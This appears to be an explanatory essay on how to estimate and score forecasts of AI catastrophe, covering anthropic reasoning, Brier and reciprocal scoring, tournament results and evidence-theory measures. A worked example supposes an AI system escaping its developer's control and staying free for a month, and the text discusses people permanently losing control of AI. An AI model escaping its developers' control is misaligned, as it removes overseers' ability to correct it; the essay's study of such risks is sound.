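If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P) and a world has a 10% chance of surviving it (Q), about 9% of surviving worlds (0.05 ÷ 0.55) will have it in their history. Survivors who took that historical frequency as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier, and if Q is zero, no surviving world will have a record of one.

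The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He agrees that we could never discover a past catastrophe that wiped everyone out, but denies that this biases our estimates of the risk. An example from the philosopher John Leslie illustrates his argument. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed a hit, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, because survival was much more likely if they did.

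The same reasoning applies to a planet's survival. Suppose an extinction event had either a 1% or a 50% chance of happening in each of ten past periods. The chance of surviving all ten is 90% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, so survival favours the lower risk by a factor of more than 900. Treating survival as uninformative because survivors always observe it ignores this evidence.

Philosophers still disagree about whether survivors should describe their evidence as "somebody survived" or "this planet survived". If the universe contains a vast number of inhabited planets, a few will survive even when the risk is high, and their inhabitants will all find that they survived. "Somebody survived" is then nearly certain whether the risk is high or low, while "this planet survived" still favours the lower risk. If Thomas is right, Shapira's objection to Robins, that the lack of past extinctions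 is barely evidence either way, was too strong.

This dispute hardly affects the answer for AI. Until very recently, no AI system could have wiped out humanity however badly it behaved, so our survival so far was almost certain whether advanced AI will turn out to be dangerous or safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 even without anthropic reasoning. Survival is, however, evidence against forecasts of catastrophe from systems like today's.

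### Evidence that hasn't arrived yet

Carlsmith has noticed that people often become much more worried about AI when a stronger model comes out, even if they expected it. He did the same. He first heard about the risk in 2013 and came to accept the arguments, but they still felt abstract to him for years. He argues that if you already know what the next model will be able to do, and know that seeing it will raise your estimate, you should raise your estimate now.

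Carlsmith relies on the averaging rule that kept the expected effect of the cruxes small: a coherent forecaster's probability today is the average of their possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. A warning sign and its absence therefore can't both be bad news. In this section's first example, the sign has a 24% chance of appearing. The forecaster's probability rises to 25% if it appears and falls to 5.3% if it doesn't, and the average is the original 10% (0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% ≈ 10%).

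A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, but they may still know whether it is more likely to rise or fall. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a forecaster at 42% has an 80% chance of becoming more worried when a future model arrives. That is coherent if, say, an alarmingly capable model would take them to 50% and a disappointing one to 10%. The likely rise of 8 percentage points balances the unlikely fall of 32, because 0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32. Someone who considers catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried as the danger fails to appear. But if most of their risk comes after a step that will probably happen, such as the invention of AGI, they may expect to become more worried first.

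The rule also limits how far an estimate can be expected to rise. Just as a sceptic at 0.1% had at most a 10% chance of rising to 1%, someone at 1% today has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, even briefly, and at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%. In general:

chance of ever reaching a higher estimate ≤ today's estimate ÷ the higher estimate

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 is 0.38%. A person with that estimate should see at most a 3.8% chance of it ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith suggests that people with very low estimates ask themselves whether they are really that sure they will never become worried. Anyone who can easily imagine a few years of news raising their estimate to 10% should already be above 0.38%.

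Regular swings in an estimate are a problem too. Carlsmith's estimate used to move between 1% and 10% with his mood. A coherent forecaster at 1% has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10%, and from there at most a 91% chance of returning to 1%. The probability of three round trips in a row is therefore below 0.1%. A forecaster who expects these swings to continue would do better to settle on a figure in between.

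These limits apply to what a forecaster should expect, not to how they should respond when evidence arrives. Carlsmith advises someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now to say "oops", because keeping the old figure for consistency would be a second mistake. A single rise from 1% to 10% doesn't prove that the 1% was unreasonable, since things with a one-in-ten chance do happen. If most of the people who were at 1% made the same move, that would be stronger evidence that 1% was unreasonable, though perhaps not by much, because they would all have been reacting to the same news.

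## Can these forecasts be shown to be calibrated?

A forecaster can follow all the rules for changing an estimate and still be badly wrong, because the rules only govern how today's estimate relates to later ones. To test the estimates themselves, we have to compare them with what happens, and for AI catastrophe there will be at most one outcome to compare them with.

### Scoring a single event

When people state probabilities in a forecasting tournament, the organisers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, as Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe. For a set of yes-or-no questions it is:

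Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1.

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability is c but reports p, they should expect their score to be worse by (p − c)². Someone who believes 1% but reports 3% should expect a score that is worse by 0.0004.

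Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without an existential catastrophe from AI. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, who gave a 0.12% chance of catastrophe, would get a Brier score of almost exactly 0, and the median concerned participant, who gave 20%, would get 0.04. Lower is better, so the sceptic would score better, but this would be weak evidence because the concerned participant also thought survival was 80% likely. The likelihood ratio is 0.9988 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.25. An observer who had trusted the two forecasts equally would now give the sceptic's a 56% chance of being the better one.

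People can score an extinction forecast only if humanity survives, in which case 0% always gets the best score. The Brier score is therefore not proper for these forecasts, because a forecaster who cares only about the score should say 0% whatever they believe. Reputations are biased in the same way, since people who warn of extinction can lose credibility if it doesn't happen but can't gain any if it does.

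### How many questions would it take?

Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so the usual way to get better evidence of it is to ask more questions. But small probabilities require a great many. Suppose a set of independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 3%. When an event doesn't happen, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.03² − 0.01² = 0.0008. When one does happen, it is worse by 0.99² − 0.97² = 0.0392, which cancels the advantage from 49 other questions. The 1% forecaster scores better overall only if fewer than 2% of the events happen.

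On average the 1% forecaster gains 0.0004 per question, but the standard deviation of that gain is about 0.004, ten times as large. Over n questions, the expected total grows in proportion to n and its standard deviation only in proportion to √n. For the expected lead to be two standard deviations, √n has to be about 20, so n is about 400. The table shows what happens with fewer questions:

| Independent questions | 1% forecaster scores better | Tie | 3% forecaster scores better |
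|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 68% | – | 32% |
| 100 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| 400 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

Telling 0.1% from 0.3% would take about 4,000 questions. The other common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely, and the penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that then occurred. But it doesn't make the test any quicker, since separating 1% from 3% to the same standard would take about 580 questions.

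The widest disagreement about AI would be the easiest to settle by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If 65 independent worlds each faced the same danger, the number that suffered a catastrophe would almost certainly show whether 0.12% or 20% was closer to the truth. We have only one world, and results from questions on other subjects, however many, can't replace the other 64 without an argument that skill at those subjects carries over to forecasting AI catastrophe.

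Large samples do exist for forecasts on ordinary subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, over periods from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied. The researchers also found systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas, which the good overall result had hidden.

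### The tournament's first results

Short-run questions are the most obvious substitute for the distant one. The 2022 tournament that produced the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% for extinction by AI also included questions with much earlier deadlines, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI that then happened:

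| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Someone who had said 50% each time would have scored much better than both groups.

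The experts did better than the superforecasters, but how much better depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the experts' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000, a likelihood ratio of 65 in the experts' favour. But faster general progress in language models probably caused all four. If the results were as dependent as possible, the probability of all four would be the lowest figure in each group's column, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the ratio would be less than 4.

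Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, though experts were less accurate on some topics, such as clean technology. Experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups did far better overall than educated members of the public.

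However, the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change method would give every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero. It would get an excellent score each year until one happened, so its success is weak evidence about rare disasters.

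The institute wanted to know whether the more accurate forecasters were also the more worried ones. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

This is only weak evidence that no relationship exists. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes on the order of 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of each person's score, which would hide any moderate relationship. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone could understand AI unusually well and still rank in the middle.

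### Scored forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores more recent forecasts, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
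|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

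The forecasts of test scores were quite good, but those of AI's effects on the world were much worse. The forecasters gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for hacking, 65% for autonomous action, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters, but these three are the closest to the subject of catastrophe.

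People who expected such AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As with the tournament, we can't tell from this survey which side to trust about the long run.

Over the following months most forecasters were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it too, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters did especially badly on the Millennium Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Williams (2026), in *An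 Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters then put the chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year at 10%. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The second forecast assumed the first success, so someone who gave both numbers had given the pair a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. But people remember these forecasts because they failed so badly, and a fair test has to include the forgotten questions too.

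The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In August and September 2025, the institute's expert panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) notes that many of the panelists with low forecasts pointed to the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award, so they were partly forecasting how long the prize committee would take.

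Some forecasts of AI progress have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems rapidly automating AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's co-authors, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the error is much larger outside benchmarks. Forecasters often extend METR's trend in the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete. Naam compared such extensions with records of how OpenAI's own staff use AI and found that the extensions overstated the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time by a factor of 33. The factor for Google was 41.

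Todd and Naam can both be right, because AI has improved faster on tests than most people expected and has been less dependable in messy real work than the tests suggest. The choice of measure can therefore determine which forecasters look good. Sometimes the chosen measure is also too imprecise to show whether a forecast was right. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a task length of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, METR's estimate for a new model was 12 hours, and Cotra thought the prediction was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But METR's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range Cotra had predicted.

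### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome, even on questions about human extinction. Organisers split forecasters into groups and pay each person according to how close they come to another group's median forecast.

This need not reward conformity over accuracy, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains. The groups can't coordinate, so each has to guess what the other will settle on. If each expects the other to try to be accurate, the best way to predict the other's answer is to work out the most accurate answer it can.

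Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned some forecasters to this method, which rewards them for predicting each other's forecasts, and others to a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes. On questions that could be checked against outcomes, the two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

Reciprocal scoring cannot reveal a mistake that everyone shares. A superforecaster in 2022 who gave AI a 60% chance of reaching the Olympiad gold standard by 2025 would have earned a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), against 0.95 for someone who gave 2.3%. Under reciprocal scoring, the same person would have lost money for being right, because their forecast was nearly 58 percentage points from the superforecasters' figure. To score well, someone who believes that extinction has a 20% probability, and knows that the other group consists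 of superforecasters, should write down something near 0.4%.

The choice of the other group therefore matters. Reciprocal scoring works best when the forecasters have the same evidence and agree on how to interpret it, which is plainly not true of AI catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes it as a supplement to ordinary scoring, and also as a way to judge the usefulness of questions and the insight of explanations.

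The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, in the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risks. This would support the low estimates if people who predict forecasts well also tend to predict events well. But the participants with the best short-run accuracy were no less worried than the rest, and people with ordinary opinions may find it easier to guess what others think.

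### Forecasts over decades

Very few people have recorded numerical forecasts and then waited 25 years to check them. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research first identified superforecasters, asked specialists and generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. When he and his colleagues scored the answers, the specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even in the short run. Accuracy also declined faster with time on borders.

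Long-range forecasting is therefore not hopeless, and forecasters who do better over short periods may also do better over longer ones. So the experts' better results on the four AI questions are a modest reason to prefer their forecasts of AI progress. This evidence may apply less well to an AI catastrophe, which would happen once and perhaps quickly. Tetlock could score forecasts for many countries, and the spread of nuclear weapons was a slow process with decades of history behind it.

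### Agreeing beforehand on what would count

Forecasters who disagree about 2100 may also disagree about 2030, and they can use those nearer events to test their world models. For this to work, they need to find a precursor, an event due within a few years to which they give different probabilities, and to write down beforehand what they would conclude from each result. Take two imaginary forecasters and the question of whether, by 2030, an AI system will escape its developer's control and stay free for a month:

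| | Sceptic | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe today | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of an escape by 2030 | 5% | 40% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it happens | 10% | 35% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.53% | 10% |

Both forecasters are coherent, since each one's later estimates average out to today's. An observer who trusts their two models equally starts at 10.5%. An escape is eight times as likely on the worried forecaster's model (40% against 5%), so if one happens, the observer should raise that model's weight to 89%, which raises the estimate to 32%. If no escape happens, the weight should fall to 39% and the estimate to about 4%.

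A conditional tree extends this to several steps. Each possible answer to the 2030 question leads to a new question about, say, 2035, chosen to be the most informative in that case. Forecasters give a probability at every branch. When a date arrives, they learn which branch they are on and can score that step without waiting for the later questions to resolve.

Good precursors are hard to find. Even one of the best cruxes from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration would have reduced the disagreement by only about 5%. For many candidates, one outcome would also be much stronger evidence than the other. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the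 superforecasters by only 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or 1.09 to 1.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows why the conclusions need to be written down beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams suggests that the ability to prove such theorems might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The proof surprised forecasters. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that users of the forecasting site Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035, though some of those forecasts were probably out of date. But optimists and pessimists had never agreed on how much a proof by 2026 should change an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, so each side could interpret it in its own way afterwards.

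Alexander reports that researchers at the institute are also testing conditional forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one thing and replay from that point as often as they like, which gives a true frequency for an event that happens only once in each game. They want to know how much accuracy forecasters lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional ones. About a year earlier, AI forecasting systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, although the best systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary ones.

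### How far does skill on near questions carry over?

Forecasters can be accurate on one question about AI and far off on a closely related one. Participants in Epoch AI's survey predicted test scores well over twelve months, but for the same period they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated the rise in public concern about sevenfold. Revenue and public concern depend on how people respond to AI as well as on how capable it is. The same is true of a catastrophe, and forecasts of one also cover a longer period.

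Carlsmith's six premises help show which parts of a forecast a good track record supports. Someone who has predicted AI progress well deserves extra trust on the first premise, whether people can build the systems, and probably on the second, whether they will want to. Short-run questions relevant to the third and fourth, which concern alignment and serious damage, are only now becoming available as developers and outside testers record how AI systems misbehave. Nobody has a track record on the fifth, whether people would permanently lose control after a disaster had begun.

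The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave that fifth premise only 5%. Other superforecasters' mistaken forecasts about mathematics and benchmarks don't refute this figure, because it isn't a forecast of AI progress. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, prices and conflicts, most of which were resolved within about a year. That reputation gives little reason to trust the 5%, so its credibility depends on the arguments they gave for it.

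## Is one probability the right way to state this uncertainty?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting the later steps towards an AI catastrophe, so some critics think governments should ignore probability estimates of it. Others argue that no amount of ordinary evidence could narrow the estimate to one figure, or that forecasters should report what they know separately from what they don't.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

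In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they do object to governments using the forecasts to set policy. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, so anyone whose probability estimate supports the restriction must be able to justify that estimate.

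One way to justify a probability is to count past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the drivers it uses for comparison, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't infer from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

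A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

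That leaves judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Their written reasons included speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record couldn't reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the accurate one had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

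It would take a trillion questions mainly because the two forecasters are predicting different events, so luck accounts for most of the difference between their scores. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%. The conclusion still holds, because nobody has 1,000 resolved questions that resemble extinction by AI.

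### What a decision implies

A government can't avoid the problem by waiting for a better estimate, because waiting is also a decision. If it rejects a $10 billion precaution against $10 trillion of harm only because of the cost, it is acting as if the probability of that harm were below 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that, because the risk is uncertain, the policies should also be good on balance if it is high. Someone who checks only the low-risk case has already assumed that high risk is improbable.

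Vague words make such assumptions harder to see. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that figure is about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. Without the numbers, nobody would have noticed how differently they and Khan use the term.

This reply doesn't make any particular forecast trustworthy. A government's decision also shows only whether its probability estimate is above or below a threshold, and the government may have refused a precaution because it was unfair to the people who would pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's request that forecasters explain their methods and evidence is reasonable however large the risk is.

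Another reader pointed out that a government can't learn from a single probability what a policy would achieve. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of an impact would be near zero, but the deflection would still be necessary. Even "no precautions" is hard to define for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable to sell them.

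Forecasters can deal with this by giving one probability with the policy and another without it. One person might think a licensing law would cut the risk from 10% to 7%, and another that it would cut the risk from 3% to zero. The second person's p(doom) is much lower, but the law is equally valuable to both because each expects it to lower the risk by 3 percentage points.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that a single probability hides the judgements behind it. Researchers may know when a model can be made to deceive people, or how a particular alignment technique fails, but they must make a series of further judgements to get from there to a "15% chance of extinction". A chain of premises like Carlsmith's partly answers this objection, since readers can see each judgement and replace it with their own.

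### When rival models predict the same present

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't find the right number for p(doom). It calls a probability canonical if the evidence would lead all reasonable scientific frameworks to roughly the same figure, as it would for the chance of an asteroid impact, and argues that p(doom) doesn't meet this standard.

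Take two world models, one that gives catastrophe a probability of 2% and one that gives it 40%, and suppose that both correctly predict everything that has happened in AI so far. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so a forecaster has to keep the weights they started with. Someone who began with a 90% weight on the safer model gets:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

Someone who began with a 10% weight on it gets 36.2%. Another year that fits both models equally well won't bring these two people any closer to agreement. The essay calls this evidential screening, because the evidence doesn't test the part of the models that differs.

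Econometricians would call the probability of catastrophe partially identified, meaning that the data confine it to a range but can't narrow it further. The idea comes from Charles Manski. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people a yes-or-no question, and 20 say yes, 60 say no and 20 refuse to answer. The true share of yes is somewhere between 20% and 40%. Asking a million people won't narrow the range if a fifth of them still refuse. The pollster can get a single figure of 25% only by assuming that those who refused would split the same way as those who answered. In the AI example, the range is 2% to 40%, and the starting weights are the assumption that reduces it to a single figure.

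A neutral rule for choosing the weights would solve the problem, but simplicity doesn't provide one, because it depends on the programming language. The simplicity rule writes each model as a computer program and halves its weight for every extra bit of length. The essay contrasts Nick Bostrom's picture of AGI as risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die with Yudkowsky's parody, in which AGI is an incoming asteroid. If a language suited to the asteroid picture makes the 40% model 10 bits shorter than its 2% rival, the 40% model gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight and the overall probability of catastrophe is 39.96%. If a language suited to the surgery picture makes the 40% model 10 bits longer, the overall probability is 2.04%.

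New evidence can even widen the disagreement between the two sides. If an AI model finds many previously unknown software flaws, one side may conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than people can control them, while the other may expect the scare to lead to regulation before anything worse happens.

A reader objected that people can forecast unprecedented events when they understand the causes. Aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still predict what a moon-sized one would do to it. The reader added that the everyday world provides a huge amount of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, which people who disagree about AI use to question each other's models. The essay's author agreed about the meteor, but replied that the aliens would all accept the same physics, while people disagree about the mechanism in the case of AI. Even a large amount of evidence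 doesn't help if both sides' models predict all of it.

That reply assumes that the evidence fits the leading models of AI risk equally well. The essay proves that the starting weights dominate if this is true, but it doesn't show that it is true. The models usually disagree about something that will happen sooner. In the example of the software flaws, one side expects regulation, so its model should lose weight if none arrives. Its supporters could adjust the model afterwards, but a model that needs adjusting after every surprise deserves less trust than one whose predictions were correct.

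Evidential screening better describes the last step, whether people would permanently lose control, because both sides can so far cite the same uneventful record. As a remedy, the essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance on what would count as a precursor.

### Can anyone test for "permanent loss"?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* also finds a problem with defining existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A forecaster can estimate a probability by simulating many possible futures and counting those that contain a catastrophe. This requires a test that can determine, in a finite time, whether each future contains one.

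"Permanent loss" means that after some point humanity never recovers. A simulation that has run for a million years without a recovery could still produce one the next year, so any test that stops must misjudge some futures. A simple test misjudges many futures. Forecasters can reduce these errors with a more elaborate test, but they have to supply the extra details from their own view of the world, because neither data nor computation can provide them.

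A permanent loss can still have a definite probability. For example, a gambler might start with $1 and keep betting $1 at a time, with a 60% chance of winning each bet. The probability that the gambler never goes broke is exactly 1/3, even though nobody could watch long enough to confirm that outcome. The essay is about models rich enough to contain any possible computation, and no general formula gives the probability for these as one does for the gambler. It gives forecasters a good reason to distrust precise figures for "permanent loss", particularly when they haven't said what would count as one.

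Philosophers have several definitions of existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining it as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value. People can judge a loss of expected value without waiting forever, but they need probabilities to calculate it, so two people with different probabilities could disagree about whether a catastrophe had already happened. The tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors avoids most of these difficulties, but it leaves out permanent disempowerment.

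### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the Belief in his guilt is 80%. The other 20% is the chance that the witness is unreliable and tells us nothing either way. That isn't evidence of innocence, so the Plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

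Lohn's main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

| Question about the next roll | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? (Belief) | 1 known star out of 6 sides | 1/6, or 17% |
| How likely is a star, judging by the sides you have seen? | 1 star out of 3 seen sides | 1/3, or 33% |
| How plausible is a star? (Plausibility) | 4 sides out of 6 that might have one | 4/6, or 67% |

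Lohn writes this state of knowledge as the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which lists evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. The three parts always add up to 1. For AI catastrophe, one possible triplet is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which describes someone with very little evidence either way. Their Belief is 0.1% and their Plausibility is 0.1% + 99.6% = 99.7%.

There is more than one way to turn this triplet into a probability. Lohn leaves out the ignorance and compares only the evidence for and against:

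0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.003) = 25%

The "pignistic" rule, which the mathematician Philippe Smets proposed for people who have to bet, splits the ignorance evenly between the outcomes:

0.001 + 0.996 ÷ 2 = 49.9%

For the die, leaving out the ignorance gives 33%, which amounts to assuming that a third of the unseen sides have stars, like the seen ones. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives 42%, because it assumes that half of them do. The choice makes little difference when you have seen half the die, but it determines almost the whole answer when 99.6% is unknown. Splitting the ignorance also has the same problem as indifference, because the answer depends on how you divide the outcomes. With three outcomes (extinction, disempowerment with survivors, and neither), the pignistic probability of catastrophe is 66.5%.

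The triplet preserves information that a single number loses. A forecaster with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] also gives catastrophe a probability of 25% but has nothing left to learn, while one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] might change their mind completely after one good study.

People with very different probabilities can also have the same Belief. Before the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave 0.1% and the median concerned participant 25%. Lohn shows that these triplets would produce those figures:

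| Group | For | Against | Ignorance | Probability, leaving out ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

On these numbers, the groups agree about how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree about the case against it. But nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn thinks their written reasons suggest different Beliefs. The table is more useful for testing what a sceptic means by 0.1%. A sceptic who says that half of what matters is unknown can reach 0.1% only by assuming that the unknown half is as reassuring as the known half. If they split the unknown half evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, they would get about 25%.

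### Combining two experts

Suppose that one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another 20%, and that each regards the rest as evidence against it. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, multiply each part of one by each part of the other:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 3%
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 29%

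Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71 so that it sums to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The next table adds two other interpretations of the same experts' estimates. In one, the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance. In the other, they are evidence against catastrophe, but an analyst considers each expert 30% reliable and moves 70% of each triplet into ignorance.

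| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Belief to Plausibility, Dempster | Belief to Plausibility, Yager |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% to 100% | 32% to 100% |
| Evidence against | 4.2% to 4.2% | 3% to 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | 7.8% to 58% | 7.6% to 59% |

What the experts meant matters more here than the choice of rule, at least for Belief. That supports Lohn's advice to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

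The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats each expert as a separate source of evidence against catastrophe. In Bayesian terms, the rule multiplies their odds as if both had started from 50%. If both had started from 10% and found independent evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined probability would be 28%. If they had based their estimates on the same articles, neither estimate would add much to the other. For that case, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging that turns the two triplets with 30% reliability into [0.052, 0.248, 0.7].

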